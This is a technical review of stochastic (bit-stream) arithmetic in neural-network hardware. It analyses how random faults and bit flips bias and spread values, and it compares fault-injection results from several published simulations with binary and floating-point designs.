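# Stochastic bit-stream arithmetic in neural networks: tolerance of random hardware faults and of targeted bit flips

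## Bit-stream arithmetic, network inference and hardware faults

Stochastic computing is digital arithmetic that represents a number by the share of ones in a stream of bits. The stream 0100110100 has four ones in ten places, so it stands for 0.4. Every bit has the same weight, so one wrong bit changes the value by one small step. In ordinary binary notation, the bits have different weights, and an error in the leading bit changes the number by half its range. Engineers who build neural networks from stochastic circuits often cite this difference as a reason to expect their hardware to keep working when some bits are wrong.

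Whether a whole neural network keeps the fault tolerance of a single bit-stream depends a good deal on how the network is built. This applies to random hardware faults, faults that come in groups, and bit flips chosen by an attacker. Construction matters because a stochastic network uses bit-streams for only part of its computation. It typically stores numbers as ordinary binary words, converts them to streams for the multiplications, and converts back to binary at several points.

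### Encoding and multiplication

In a stream of N bits containing n ones, the share of ones is p = n/N. In unipolar encoding, the value is p itself, which runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/N. Neural networks also need negative numbers, so most designs use bipolar encoding, where the value is 2p − 1 and runs from −1 to 1 in steps of 2/N. The ten bits 0100110100 mean 0.4 in unipolar form and −0.2 in bipolar form. The encoding depends on the gates the designer chooses and cannot be determined from the bits alone.

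The attraction is cheap multiplication. For unipolar numbers it takes one AND gate, which outputs a 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Alaghi and Hayes (2013), in *Survey of Stochastic Computing*, use the product of 4/8 and 6/8 as their example:

```
A          0 1 1 0 1 0 1 0    4/8
B          1 0 1 1 1 0 1 1    6/8
A AND B    0 0 1 0 1 0 1 0    3/8
```

This works because the probability that two independent bits are both 1 is the product of their separate probabilities. Without independence, the result becomes inaccurate. If B is written as 11011101, which still has six ones, the output becomes 01001000, or 2/8, which is close to the right answer but no longer exact. If the same stream is fed into both inputs, the output is a copy of that stream, so the circuit returns p instead of p².

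Bipolar numbers need an XNOR gate, which outputs a 1 when its inputs agree. For independent inputs with shares of ones p and q, the output's share of ones is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If the inputs stand for a = 2p − 1 and b = 2q − 1, the expression works out at (ab + 1)/2, and that is exactly the share of ones that encodes ab. Here is 0.5 times −0.5 in sixteen bits:

```
A          1101 1101 0111 1101    12/16 ones,  0.5
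B          0100 0001 1000 1000     4/16 ones, −0.5
A XNOR B   0110 0011 0000 1010     6/16 ones, −0.25
```

The drawback of bit-stream arithmetic is that each extra bit of precision doubles the length of the stream, so going from 4-bit to 8-bit precision lengthens it from 16 bits to 256. Wang, Reviriego and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Stochastic Computing (SC) Neural Networks for Internet of Things Devices*, measured how stream length affects accuracy, clock cycles and energy use in a network that classifies small pictures of clothing. With 1,024-bit streams, the accuracy loss against a floating-point version was 0.02%, and the network used 5,125 clock cycles and 7.63 millijoules. With 64-bit streams, the loss was 1.01%, and the network used 325 cycles and 0.48 millijoules.

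### Origins and revival

Two groups independently invented stochastic computing in the early 1960s. Gaines (2019), one of the inventors, recounts this history in *Origins of Stochastic Computing*. At the University of Illinois, Sergio Ribeiro, who worked with Ted Poppelbaum, suggested research on random-pulse systems in 1963, which the group there intended to use for visual pattern recognition. At Standard Telecommunication Laboratories in Harlow, England, a team was building a learning robot whose weights the researchers adjusted by hand with potentiometers. An engineer on the team had automated the adjustment with an assembly of integrated circuits. In May 1965, Brian Gaines noticed that representing the variable as the probability of a pulse would require far fewer components.

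In *Stochastic computing* (1967), Gaines acknowledged that a stochastic computer needs far more bits than a digital one to reach high precision. To represent a quantity to one part in N, a digital computer needs a number of bits that grows with log₂ N, whereas a stochastic computer needs a number that grows with N², because the error in estimating a probability shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. The first machine at Harlow had a clock of 500 cycles per second, which gave it a usable bandwidth of 0.1 cycles per second. Nine years later, in *Trends in Stochastic Computing*, he had "no dramatic progress to report". According to Alaghi and Hayes, the first international symposium on the subject, held in Toulouse in 1978, was also the last. Meanwhile, conventional circuits were getting smaller, cheaper, faster and more reliable.

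Neural networks revived interest in stochastic arithmetic. Neugebauer (2022), in *Stochastic Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis from Stuttgart, dates the first major stochastic network to 2001. It had two layers and 184 weighted connections, and was built to read the magnetic-ink characters of the E-13B font. Interest grew more widely around 2015, when designers wanted to run networks on sensors and wearables (so-called edge devices) instead of sending raw data to a server. These devices have little power and space, but even a small image classifier needs many multiplications. Neugebauer counts 288,000 per image in the first layer of a modest network for handwritten digits. A stochastic multiplier needs only one gate, so a chip can do many multiplications in parallel. Lee, Alaghi and colleagues (2017), in *Energy-Efficient Hybrid Stochastic-Binary Neural Networks for Near-Sensor Computing*,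 reported a 9.8-fold gain in energy efficiency over an all-binary design, with accuracy within 0.05%. Stochastic networks have stayed small, though. Wang and colleagues restricted their own scheme to small networks, reasoning that latency and hardware limits may keep stochastic versions of large models such as transformers uncommon.

Papers in this field nearly always list fault tolerance as an advantage, along with small area and low power. *ReSCom* (2026), on a spiking-network accelerator, credits stochastic computing with "inherent robustness" to transient faults, based on earlier literature. *From Entropy Source to Stochastic Bit-Stream* (Moghadam, Masum and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a flipped bit shifts the encoded value only slightly. *FALCON* (2026) reports simulations of an in-memory design that kept working under substantial injected errors, but, as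 is common, its system-level test was an image-processing filter. Neugebauer pointed out in 2022 that researchers had shown fault tolerance for image-processing circuits, but that stochastic networks contain newer components with very different structures, which nobody had examined in detail.

### A weight's path through a stochastic network

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies an activation function to the sum. The activation function is a fixed curve such as the hyperbolic tangent, which maps any sum to a value between −1 and 1. The result, called an activation, becomes an input to the next layer. In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes its inputs from a small window of the previous layer, and all neurons that detect the same feature share one set of weights. Pooling layers then shrink the output,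 usually by keeping the largest value in each small block. Training sets the weights, and inference means running the trained network on new inputs. Classification accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly.

Designers usually train a network in software with high-precision numbers, then quantise the weights, rounding each to a few bits. Ren, Li and colleagues (2016), in *SC-DCNN*, found that seven bits per weight were enough for their stochastic version of LeNet-5, a classic network for recognising handwritten digits. With seven, seven and six bits per weight in its three layers, the network misclassified 1.65% of the digits, 0.12 percentage points more than the software version.

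One formula for storing weights maps the range from −1 to 1 onto the whole numbers from 0 to 127, so a weight of 0.3 becomes 83, or 1010011 in binary. On-chip memory holds the weight as this ordinary binary number. If the leading bit flips, the weight drops from about 0.30 to about −0.70 before it is converted to a bit-stream.

The stochastic number generator then compares the stored 83 with a fresh 7-bit random number in each clock cycle and outputs a 1 if the random number is smaller, so about 83 of every 128 output bits are ones. The random numbers generally come from a shift register with feedback, which steps through a fixed sequence that looks random. All of this hardware is conventional binary logic. Moghadam and colleagues note that a flip in the shift register's state changes every bit that follows, whereas a flip in the finished stream changes only one bit.

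An XNOR gate then multiplies the weight's stream by an input's stream. In the gate and on the wires around it, all bits count equally, as in the textbook account.

Addition is harder, since the sum of several numbers between −1 and 1 can fall outside the range that a stream can express. A multiplexer avoids this by passing on one randomly selected input per cycle, which yields the average of the inputs but discards most of their bits. With 64 inputs and 1,024-bit streams, Ren and colleagues measured a mean absolute error of 1.58, which is far too large when the sum is the input to a function as steep as the hyperbolic tangent. Many designs therefore use a parallel counter, which counts the ones across all the product streams in each clock cycle and outputs the count as a binary number. The result is a hybrid, a sequence of N small binary words. The bits within a word have unequal weights,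 but each word contributes only one cycle's count to the total.

In the most accurate version of *SC-DCNN*, pooling comes next, although Neugebauer describes a typical layout in which the activation function comes first. Finding the largest of four streams normally means waiting for all of them to end. Ren and colleagues avoid the wait by cutting the streams into short segments. Binary accumulators add up each stream's current segment, and the stream with the highest total supplies the output for the next segment. The activation function is a counter that moves up or down with the incoming values and stops at either end of its range. In its simplest form, it outputs a 1 in the upper half of the range and a 0 in the lower half, producing a stream that approximates the hyperbolic tangent. The counter's position is also a binary number, and it carries over from one cycle to the next. The output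 is again a bit-stream, so it can go straight into the next layer. At the end of the network, or of its stochastic part, another counter adds up the ones to give a binary result.

| Stage | What the hardware holds | Weight of the bits |
|---|---|---|
| Weight memory | Binary word, about 7 bits | Unequal |
| Number generator | Binary weight and binary random number | Unequal |
| Multiplication | Bit-streams | Equal |
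| Addition by counting | One binary count per clock cycle | Unequal within a count, equal between counts |
| Pooling | Binary totals that select an input | Unequal |
| Activation | Binary counter position, bit-stream output | Unequal in the counter, equal in the output |
| Conversion to binary | Binary total | Unequal |

The practice of storing quantities as binary words and converting them to proportions of ones only for computation is as old as the field, appearing in Gaines's 1967 paper. Lee and colleagues depart from it by making only the first layer stochastic and leaving the rest of the network in binary, so most of their stored weights never become streams. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *An Area and Energy Efficient Design*, considered storing each weight as a 128-bit stream, which makes the number generators for the weights unnecessary. In conventional on-chip memory this raised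 power from 1.06 to 7.04 watts. In domain-wall memory, a magnetic technology that packs many bits onto one nanowire, it lowered power from 0.76 to 0.46 watts and area from 5.96 to 0.15 square millimetres. Storing weights as equally weighted bits is therefore feasible, but these savings depend on an unusual kind of memory.

### Kinds of fault

A soft error is a bit flip that leaves the circuit undamaged, for example when a charged particle strikes a memory cell. The wrong bit stays until something overwrites it. A multi-bit upset is a single soft-error event that flips several bits, usually neighbours. A stuck bit always reads as 0, or always as 1, whatever the circuit writes to it. A timing error happens when a signal arrives too late for the clock tick and a register captures the wrong value. Designers sometimes knowingly risk timing errors to save energy. *Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning*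 (2022) explains that they lower the supply voltage because stochastic circuits are thought to tolerate faults, and that beyond a critical point timing violations and bit flips may occur. An attacker can also flip bits deliberately, for instance by using Rowhammer, a disturbance effect in memory chips.

The importance of soft errors depends on where the hardware operates. *FKeras* (Weng, Meza and colleagues, 2024) describes a chip for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN that compresses detector data with a network of about 2,000 six-bit weights, in radiation roughly a thousand times that of space. The stored weights are more exposed than the activations, which stay in the chip's memory for at most one clock cycle. The designers protect the weights by keeping three copies and taking a majority vote, which adds an overhead of 200% on a chip with an area budget of four square millimetres. Although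 the network uses conventional arithmetic, this overhead gives an idea of how much built-in fault tolerance could save.

The pattern of a fault matters more than its cause when judging the experiments. A random fault is a bit error whose position and timing are unrelated to the computation, and experimenters usually model such faults as independent flips at a fixed rate. Correlated faults affect several bits together, persist over time, or flip bits more often in one direction than the other. They include multi-bit upsets, stuck bits and often timing errors. A targeted bit flip is one whose position an attacker has chosen for its effect on the network.

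The bit error rate is the probability that a given bit flips, and it means little without a stated exposure, such as one clock cycle or one hour in memory. The chance of an error also grows with the number of bits. At a rate of one in a thousand, a 7-bit word has a 0.7% chance of containing an error and a 128-bit stream has a 12% chance. A network that computes on streams will therefore have many more errors than one that computes on words, so the argument for its tolerance must be that each error does much less harm.

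## What averaging over a bit-stream removes and what it leaves

The argument that a stochastic network tolerates hardware faults needs five premises:

1. Every bit in a stream carries the same weight.
2. Bits flip independently of one another.
3. Faults strike the stream itself and spare the binary circuits around it.
4. Later circuits pass errors on without enlarging them.
5. The network as a whole tolerates small errors in its values.

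Where faults occur and how errors spread depend on the hardware. Neugebauer concludes that the tolerance of a single stream does not in general carry over to a whole system, partly because an error in a sequential circuit (one with memory) can affect later clock cycles. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, give a condition for errors to grow with depth. If each layer multiplies the squared error it receives by λ² and adds a fixed amount of its own, the error levels off when λ is below 1 and grows exponentially when λ is above 1.

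Liu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Special Session - Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning*, attribute the network's own tolerance to activation functions, pooling and outputs that depend only on which score is highest. They add that this tolerance does not guarantee protection against hardware faults, because accuracy can vary substantially from one pattern of faults to another. The protection from equal weight and independence is easier to assess, because it can be calculated exactly with basic probability theory.

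### One stream under independent flips

Take a unipolar stream of N bits with value x, and let each bit flip with probability p. A bit ends up as a 1 if it started as a 1 and survived, or started as a 0 and flipped. The average value after the faults is therefore

```
x(1 − p) + (1 − x)p  =  x + p(1 − 2x)
```

With x = 0.9, p = 0.05 and N = 1,024, the stream starts with about 922 ones and 102 zeros. Faults turn about 46 of the ones into zeros and about 5 of the zeros into ones. The stream loses a net total of about 41 ones, and its value falls to 0.86.

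Chen, Alaghi and Hayes (2014), in *Behavior of stochastic circuits under severe error conditions*, derive the same formula. They also point out, as does Neugebauer, that flips in opposite directions cancel. On average, they cancel completely only when the stream has as many ones as zeros. When one kind of bit is more common, more bits of that kind flip, so faults shift the stream's value towards 0.5 on average, and this shift is the bias.

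The spread around the new average is much smaller. Each bit has probability p of contributing an error of size 1/N, so the variance of its error is p(1 − p)/N². The errors are independent, so their variances add up to p(1 − p)/N over N bits. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.007, and about 95% of runs end between 0.846 and 0.874. The correct value of 0.9 is nearly six standard deviations from the new average.

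A longer stream narrows the spread but does not change the bias. Quadrupling the number of bits halves the standard deviation, but the average stays at 0.86, even with a million bits. For this value and flip rate, the bias exceeds the spread from flips in any stream longer than about 30 bits, and most designs use streams longer than that. Extra length keeps reducing the total error toward zero only at x = 0.5, where the bias is zero.

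Real streams also fluctuate without any faults. Chen and colleagues treat each bit as a random draw, so that even a fault-free stream has a variance of x(1 − x)/N. Their formula for the mean squared error combines everything:

```
p²(1 − 2x)²  +  [ x(1 − x) + p(1 − p)(1 − 2x)² ] / N
```

The part before the bracket is the squared bias, and N does not appear in it. In the example it comes to 0.0016, against 0.00012 for the rest, so bias makes up 93% of the mean squared error. (The flips seem to add less than p(1 − p)/N here because they also dampen the stream's original fluctuation.)

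The size of the fluctuations in a fault-free stream depends on its generator. In tests by Moghadam and colleagues, 256-bit streams from a true random source had a mean absolute error of about 0.02. Streams from a Sobol generator, which uses a fixed sequence that covers the range very evenly, had an error of 0.0019. When the researchers injected errors at rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the error of a Sobol generator with a comparator rose to 0.053, 0.102 and 0.151. Bias alone would give 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 if the test values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The close match gives the formula some support, but it isn't a clean test because the researchers flipped bits at the inputs of the generator's components as well as in the finished stream.

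All of this assumes that bits flip independently. Bacellar and colleagues consider independent flips a fair model of isolated memory upsets, or of memories laid out so that one physical event does not hit several bits of the same number. If faults are correlated, the variance may not fall as 1/N.

### The same flips in a binary word

A stream and a binary word are both sums of weighted bits, so one calculation covers them. If the bits have weights w₁, w₂ and so on, a flip adds the bit's weight when the bit was 0 and subtracts it when the bit was 1. For independent flips at rate p:

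```
average shift  =  p × (sum of all weights − 2x)
variance       =  p(1 − p) × (sum of squared weights)
```

In a stream of N bits, each bit has weight 1/N, so the weights sum to 1 and their squares sum to 1/N. In an 8-bit binary fraction, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. They sum to 255/256, and their squares sum to about 1/3. The bias is nearly identical in the two codes because it depends on the sum of the weights. The spread depends on the sum of the squares, so a binary word has about the same spread as a three-bit stream, and adding bits to the word barely changes it.

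Bacellar and colleagues prove the corresponding result for signed integers of B bits, where the variance is p(1 − p)(4^B − 1)/3 and the average shift of a weight w is −p(1 + 2w). The nearest 8-bit word to 0.9 is 11100110, or 230/256. At a flip rate of 5% it compares with the 1,024-bit stream as follows:

| | 1,024-bit stream | 8-bit word |
|---|---|---|
| Value before faults | 0.900 | 0.898 |
| Average value after faults | 0.860 | 0.858 |
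| Spread from flips | 0.007 | 0.126 |
| Expected number of flips | 51 | 0.4 |
| Chance of no flip at all | practically zero | 66% |

The stream's only advantage is therefore the smaller spread of its error. Equal weights minimize this spread because they give the smallest sum of squared weights among all N-bit codes whose weights sum to 1. The calculation doesn't assume that the ones come in random order, so the result holds for any unary code, meaning any code in which all bits have the same weight.

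The stream is almost always off by about 0.04, while the word is usually intact. In 5% of cases, however, the word's leading bit flips, which by itself lowers the value to 0.40. In 81% of cases the four leading bits all survive, and the word is then off by at most 0.035, less than the stream's typical error.

The stream avoids the rare, large errors that flips cause in the word, so the size of its advantage depends on how one measures error. Flips cause about ten times as much mean squared error in the word as in the stream, because that measure gives large deviations heavy weight. Mean absolute error is similar for both, at 0.04 for the stream and between 0.04 and 0.05 for the word.

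The damage from a large error depends partly on the activation function. Bacellar and colleagues show that a bounded function, such as the hyperbolic tangent, limits this damage. The rectified linear unit, which sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, passes on a large positive error in full.

Chen and colleagues compared a 32-bit stream with a 5-bit word at equal flip rates. The stream had more error at low rates, because of its own random fluctuation, and less at higher rates. Averaged over flip rates from 0.1% to 25%, its mean squared error was about half that of the word. Calculated from their formulas, the crossover is at a flip rate of about 0.9% for the value 0.9 and about 2.4% for the value 0.5. A more even generator would lower these crossover rates, because the stream would start with less error.

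Floating-point numbers are much less tolerant of bit flips than fixed-point words because they store a separate exponent. Bacellar and colleagues give an example in which flipping one exponent bit changes 0.001 to 10,000. Wang, Niknia and colleagues (2022) compared a stochastic network with a floating-point one in *Fault Tolerant Triplet Networks for Training and Inference*. Part of the gap in such a test comes from the floating-point network's exponent bits.

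### Shrinkage in products, sums and activations

In bipolar encoding, the bias shrinks every value towards zero by the same factor, because substituting y = 2x − 1 into the formula for the average gives (1 − 2p)y. At a flip rate of p = 0.05, the factor is 0.9, so a value of 0.8 becomes 0.72. Zero stays at zero, and the average keeps its sign as long as the flip rate is below 50%. The spread is twice that of the unipolar value, because one flip moves the value by 2/N instead of 1/N.

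If faults hit both inputs of an XNOR multiplier, and the two streams are independent, the average output is

```
(1 − 2p)a × (1 − 2p)b  =  (1 − 2p)² ab
```

which is 0.81ab at a flip rate of 5%. Wang, Ni and Liu (2024), in *Can Stochastic Computing Truly Tolerate Bit Flips?*, used this to correct the output. If the engineer knows p, dividing the product by (1 − 2p)² should remove the bias. They ran 100 trials at each flip rate and recorded the root-mean-square error of the multiplier:

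| Flip rate | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0011 | n/a |
| 1% | 0.0164 | 0.0011 |
| 5% | 0.0514 | 0.0015 |
| 10% | 0.0941 | 0.0021 |

Nearly all of the error was therefore bias, and the error left after the correction was close to that of a fault-free multiplier. The correction requires a known flip rate that is the same for both inputs. It would not help a binary word, even though the word's average shrinks in much the same way. Dividing by 0.9 would make the two-thirds of words without faults wrong, and would do little to correct a word that had lost its leading bit.

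Unipolar multiplication has no such tidy rule. With flips on both inputs, an AND gate gives an average of

```
(1 − 2p)² xy  +  p(1 − 2p)(x + y)  +  p²
```

The faulty product depends on x and y separately, so it isn't enough to recover xy. Small products also have large relative errors. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a gate multiplies 0.2 by 0.3, and faults flip 5% of its output bits. The average result is 0.104 instead of 0.06, an error of 73%. In bipolar encoding, faults barely change small values, which helps a network with many weights near zero.

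A neuron next adds up its products. If each product has shrunk by the same factor, so has the sum. With n independent products of similar size and the same sign, the sum grows in proportion to n, but its spread grows only in proportion to √n. Wide sums therefore average out some of the random error, in binary words as well as in bit-streams. On a scale from −1 to 1, a single 8-bit weight has a spread of about 0.25 at a 5% flip rate. The average of 256 such weights has a spread of about 0.016, close to the 0.014 of a single 1,024-bit stream. Averaging 256 streams would reduce their spread by the same factor, so it would still be smaller than that of the binary weights. For large sums, however, both spreads are small compared with a shrinkage of 10%.

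Bacellar and colleagues conclude that bias disproportionately affects wide layers, because the squared bias can grow with n² while the variance grows with n. That seems too pessimistic for this case. Apart from a small offset, the bias in their formula is 2p times the neuron's sum, so it grows in proportion to the signal.

Uniform shrinkage is harmless if the network only has to pick the largest of its final sums, since multiplying them all by 0.81 does not change their order. Max pooling and rectified linear units also preserve a common factor. However, many networks add a constant to each neuron's sum. This constant does not pass through a multiplier, so it may shrink less than the products and become larger relative to them.

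With the hyperbolic tangent, the factor no longer passes through intact. Wang, Ni and Liu modelled a network in which each layer computes tanh(2z), where z is the weighted sum. Under faults it computes tanh(2(1 − 2p)⁴z) instead. Their component models supply the four factors: two from the multiplier, one from the accumulator that adds up the products, and one from the activation circuit. At a flip rate of 5% the combined factor is 0.66, and the activation curve becomes flatter. Two values show the effect:

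| Argument of tanh without faults | Output without faults | Output with faults | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.317 | 31% |
| 3.0 | 0.995 | 0.962 | 3% |

The strong signal barely changes because the curve is nearly flat there, while the weak one loses almost a third of its value. The next layer therefore receives a distorted pattern of activations that no single scaling factor can correct. Faults after the activation function are less troublesome in this respect because they shrink all outputs by the same factor. At a 5% flip rate, an output of 1 becomes 0.9, and this factor combines with the others in the next layer's sum.

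Wang, Ni and Liu also give a formula that reverses the flattening, again for a known flip rate, but it has to be applied layer by layer. In their simulated network, it restored only part of the lost accuracy.

### Equal rates and equal numbers of flips

A 256-bit stream and an 8-bit word can both represent about 256 values, but the stream has 32 times as many bits. A tester who applies "the same amount of faults" to both can therefore either flip each bit with the same probability, which gives the stream 32 times as many flips on average, or flip the same number of bits in each.

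Flipping one randomly chosen bit changes the value of a 256-bit stream by 1/256, or about 0.004. The same fault changes the value of an 8-bit binary word by about 0.12 on average and 0.5 at worst. The average error is about 32 times smaller in the stream, which is the basis for the usual remark that one wrong bit barely matters.

At equal flip rates, the stream's extra flips offset that advantage. The stream gets 32 times as many flips, each with one thirty-second of the average effect, so the sizes of the individual errors add up to almost the same total in both codes. The stream has no advantage in bias, but the spread of its error is smaller by a factor of about 9 (the square root of 256/3), because many small errors partly cancel and a few large ones seldom do.

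| | 256-bit stream | 8-bit word |
|---|---|---|
| Average error from one random flip | 0.004 | 0.12 |
| Expected flips at a rate of 1% | 2.56 | 0.08 |
| Expected sum of error sizes at 1% | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Spread from flips at 1% | 0.006 | 0.057 |

Doubling the stream length halves the bias if the number of flips is fixed, because each flip shifts the average half as much. If the flip rate is fixed, the number of flips also doubles and the bias stays the same.

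Whether it is fairer to compare bit-streams and binary words at equal flip rates or at equal numbers of flips depends on the hardware. Each memory cell has its own chance of an upset, so equal rates suit a design that stores whole streams. Most designs store binary words, so the stored weight is equally exposed whichever arithmetic follows. Equal numbers make more sense for an attacker who can flip only a limited number of bits, although such an attacker would not choose them at random.

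Neither version quite fits logic gates, because a stochastic circuit has few gates but uses them for many clock cycles, while a binary circuit has many gates and may need only one cycle. Chen and colleagues compared a stochastic and a binary circuit for finding edges in images, giving every gate the same flip rate. The stochastic circuit was about two orders of magnitude smaller and ran for 32 cycles, so the binary circuit had, very roughly, three times as many opportunities for a flip per result, the reverse of the situation in memory. At a flip rate of around 2%, the binary circuit's output was almost unrecognisable, while the stochastic circuit still produced acceptable images. The test covered only the arithmetic. A complete device would also need circuits to convert between words and streams, and faults could occur there too.

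## Networks tested with scattered flips in their bit-streams

An edge detector is one small circuit, but a neural network passes errors through several layers and then produces a single label. Tests of complete networks therefore measure how much the flips reduce accuracy. Four simulation studies give enough detail to compare. Wang and colleagues (2022) compared stochastic weights with floating-point ones in triplet networks. Zhang, Lin and colleagues designed a network in which every value is a stream of two bits (*When Sorting Network Meets Parallel Bitstreams*, 2020). Aygun, Gunes and De Vleeschouwer turned one-bit weights into short streams (*Efficient and robust bitstream processing in binarized neural networks*). Sim and Lee used the only large network of the four, the photograph classifier AlexNet (*Bitstream-Based Neural Network for Scalable, Efficient, and Accurate Deep Learning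 Hardware*, 2020).

| Test | Network and images | Stream length | Where bits flip | Conventional rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Six-layer network, four image sets | 32 to 1,024 bits | One weight | 32-bit floating point |
| Zhang and colleagues | Four convolutional layers, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2 bits | Memory reads or arithmetic | 2-bit binary |
| Aygun and colleagues | Two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, MNIST | 8 or 16 bits | Pixels or weights | 8-bit pixels, 1-bit weights |
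| Sim and Lee | AlexNet, photographs (ImageNet) | Depends on the weight | Input registers | Binary multipliers |

### Ten flips among 50 million bits

A triplet network learns to place pictures of the same class close together in an abstract space. During training, three identical copies process an anchor picture, a second picture of the same class and a picture of another class. Inference needs only one copy, followed by a small classifier. Judging by its layer sizes, the copy Wang and colleagues tested had about 1.5 million weights. Without faults, its accuracy ranged from 71.9% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, to 98.9% on MNIST.

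The floating-point version stored each weight as a sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. The researchers flipped between one and ten bits, either in different weights or all in the same weight, and averaged the results over 10,000 trials. Accuracy fell in proportion to the number of flips. Ten flips in ten weights, an error rate of only about two in ten million, lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the image set.

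Flips in exponent bits caused the damage. If the leading exponent bit of the weight 0.5 flips, the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Every weight smaller than 2 has only one bit that can do this, because a flip in any other bit leaves the weight below 2. Ten random flips hit such a bit about 0.3 times on average. If those hits caused the whole loss on MNIST, each one lowered accuracy by about 12 points. The activation function, a hyperbolic tangent, probably limited the drop because its output is bounded.

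In the tests with one flip per weight, 97.2% of the trials that lost accuracy had at least one flipped exponent bit. When all flips were in one weight, the figure was 95.8%. These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because many trials would include a flipped exponent bit by chance. Exponent bits make up a quarter of each weight, so ten random flips include at least one 94% of the time. Pooled over all trials from one to ten flips, the share expected by chance is about 72%.

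A repair that the same researchers tried is better evidence. They replaced the last bit of the fraction with a parity bit, which records whether the number of ones among the exponent bits is odd or even. If the parity is wrong, the hardware sets the weight to zero. Against several flips in one weight they used eight parity bits, one for each exponent bit. Neither scheme needs extra memory, and the lost precision cost less than 0.001% in accuracy. The accuracy losses, in percentage points, were:

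| Ten flips | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In ten weights, unprotected | 3.77 | 3.16 | 2.46 | 2.97 |
| In ten weights, one parity bit each | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| In one weight, unprotected | 2.46 | 2.61 | 1.93 | 2.03 |
| In one weight, eight parity bits | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Protecting the exponent thus removed about 97% of the loss, although the flips in the other bits remained.

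For the stochastic version, the researchers matched the share of flipped bits within one weight. A 32-bit stream received one to ten flips, and longer streams received proportionally more, up to 320 flips in 1,024 bits. Accuracy barely changed as the number of flips grew. It fell as the streams became shorter, which the researchers attributed to less precise arithmetic rather than to the faults.

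Short streams also reduce accuracy on other hardware. With 16-bit streams and no injected faults, the spiking-network accelerator in *ReSCom* lost 0.24 points of accuracy on MNIST with its simplest neuron model and 7.64 points with its most complex one. Shortening the streams to save time may therefore reduce accuracy more than the faults would have.

The triplet experiment shows that stochastic weights avoid the catastrophic errors of floating point, but it provides little evidence of how they compare with other formats. One flip in a 32-bit bipolar stream moves the weight by 1/16, so ten flips move it by at most 0.625, and this happens to one weight in 1.5 million. A flip in the leading bit of an 8-bit fixed-point weight on the same scale moves it by 1, which would probably have had little effect on the network either. The test also used flip rates far below those at which flips would shrink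 every value enough to matter.

### Streams in memory and in the adder

Zhang and colleagues made a much fairer comparison, between two designs that use the same amount of memory, so equal flip rates mean equal numbers of flips. In their ternary network, all weights, activations and input pixels are −1, 0 or 1. The conventional design stores these values as the two-bit binary numbers 11, 00 and 01. The new design stores them as the two-bit streams 00, 10 and 11, where the value is the number of ones minus one, so 01 also means 0.

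The new design never converts its streams to binary. It adds with a sorting network, a grid of small comparators that moves all the ones to the front. For example, the values 0, 1, −1 and 1 have five ones among their eight bits. Sorting them gives 11111000, and subtracting the number of values, four, from the number of ones, five, gives the correct sum of 1. The fourth sorted bit is 1 whenever the sum is at least 0, and the fifth is 1 whenever the sum is at least 1. Those two bits form the neuron's output, here 11, so the activation function needs no further circuit.

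The researchers also included a traditional hybrid design, which stores binary numbers, multiplies them as four-bit streams and adds up the products in binary. They flipped each bit with a probability of 1%, 5% or 10%, either when the hardware read it from memory or during the calculation. All three designs had an accuracy of 97.36% without faults:

| Kind of error | Flip rate | Binary design | Hybrid design | All-stream design |
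|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory read | 1% | 96.02% | 96.02% | 96.61% |
| Memory read | 5% | 80.77% | 80.77% | 93.06% |
| Memory read | 10% | 40.26% | 40.26% | 81.17% |
| Calculation | 1% | 97.30% | 97.30% | 97.34% |
| Calculation | 5% | 95.77% | 95.77% | 97.19% |
| Calculation | 10% | 79.05% | 79.05% | 94.55% |

The hybrid design has no advantage over the binary one because, Zhang and colleagues explain, everything except its multiplication is binary. The figures for the two designs agree to a hundredth of a point, which suggests that one simulation served for both, since two separate random simulations would be unlikely to match so closely. The hybrid's result is therefore more an assumption about where faults matter than an independent measurement. This assumption is plausible for memory reads, because both designs store the same binary words.

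Smaller errors are only part of the reason the all-stream design tolerates flips. Every flip in its code changes a value by 1, while a flip in the binary sign bit changes it by 2. The squared weights of the two bits sum to 2 in the stream and 5 in the binary word, so flips cause 2.5 times as much variance in binary. If the hardware reads the unused binary code 10 as −2, flips also lower each binary value by p on average, in addition to the shrinkage that both codes share. This extra shift is in the same direction for every weight, so a wide sum may not average it out.

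The Peking University group later built such a chip. In *Efficient yet Accurate End-to-End SC Accelerator Design*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) report that a ternary network with 98.28% accuracy on MNIST lost on average 70% less accuracy than a binary design across a range of bit error rates. That fits the earlier simulation, where the reduction in accuracy loss for memory reads was 44% at a flip rate of 1% and over 70% at the higher rates. The chip uses a thermometer code, a non-random unary code in which all the ones come first.

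Two-bit activations are too coarse for harder images. In a test without faults, Li and colleagues found that they lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.27% to 84.18%. Adding 16-bit streams that bypass the convolutions recovered most of the loss. However, Li and colleagues report results for different error rates only for the MNIST network.

### Copies of a one-bit weight

In a binarised network, every weight and activation is −1 or 1 and takes up one bit. Aygun and colleagues replaced each weight with a stream of 8 or 16 identical bits. They also turned the pixels into streams, while the ordinary binarised network kept them as 8-bit binary numbers. A neuron in the stochastic version lines up all its product streams and outputs 1 if more than half of the bits are ones. The underlying network was 98.27% accurate on MNIST.

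Flipping bits in the pixels greatly reduced the ordinary network's accuracy, but the stochastic versions lost much less. An 8-bit stream uses the same number of bits as an 8-bit binary pixel, so the gain comes from the encoding and not from extra memory. The stream can represent only nine shades of grey, but this matters little for handwritten digits, which are mostly black and white.

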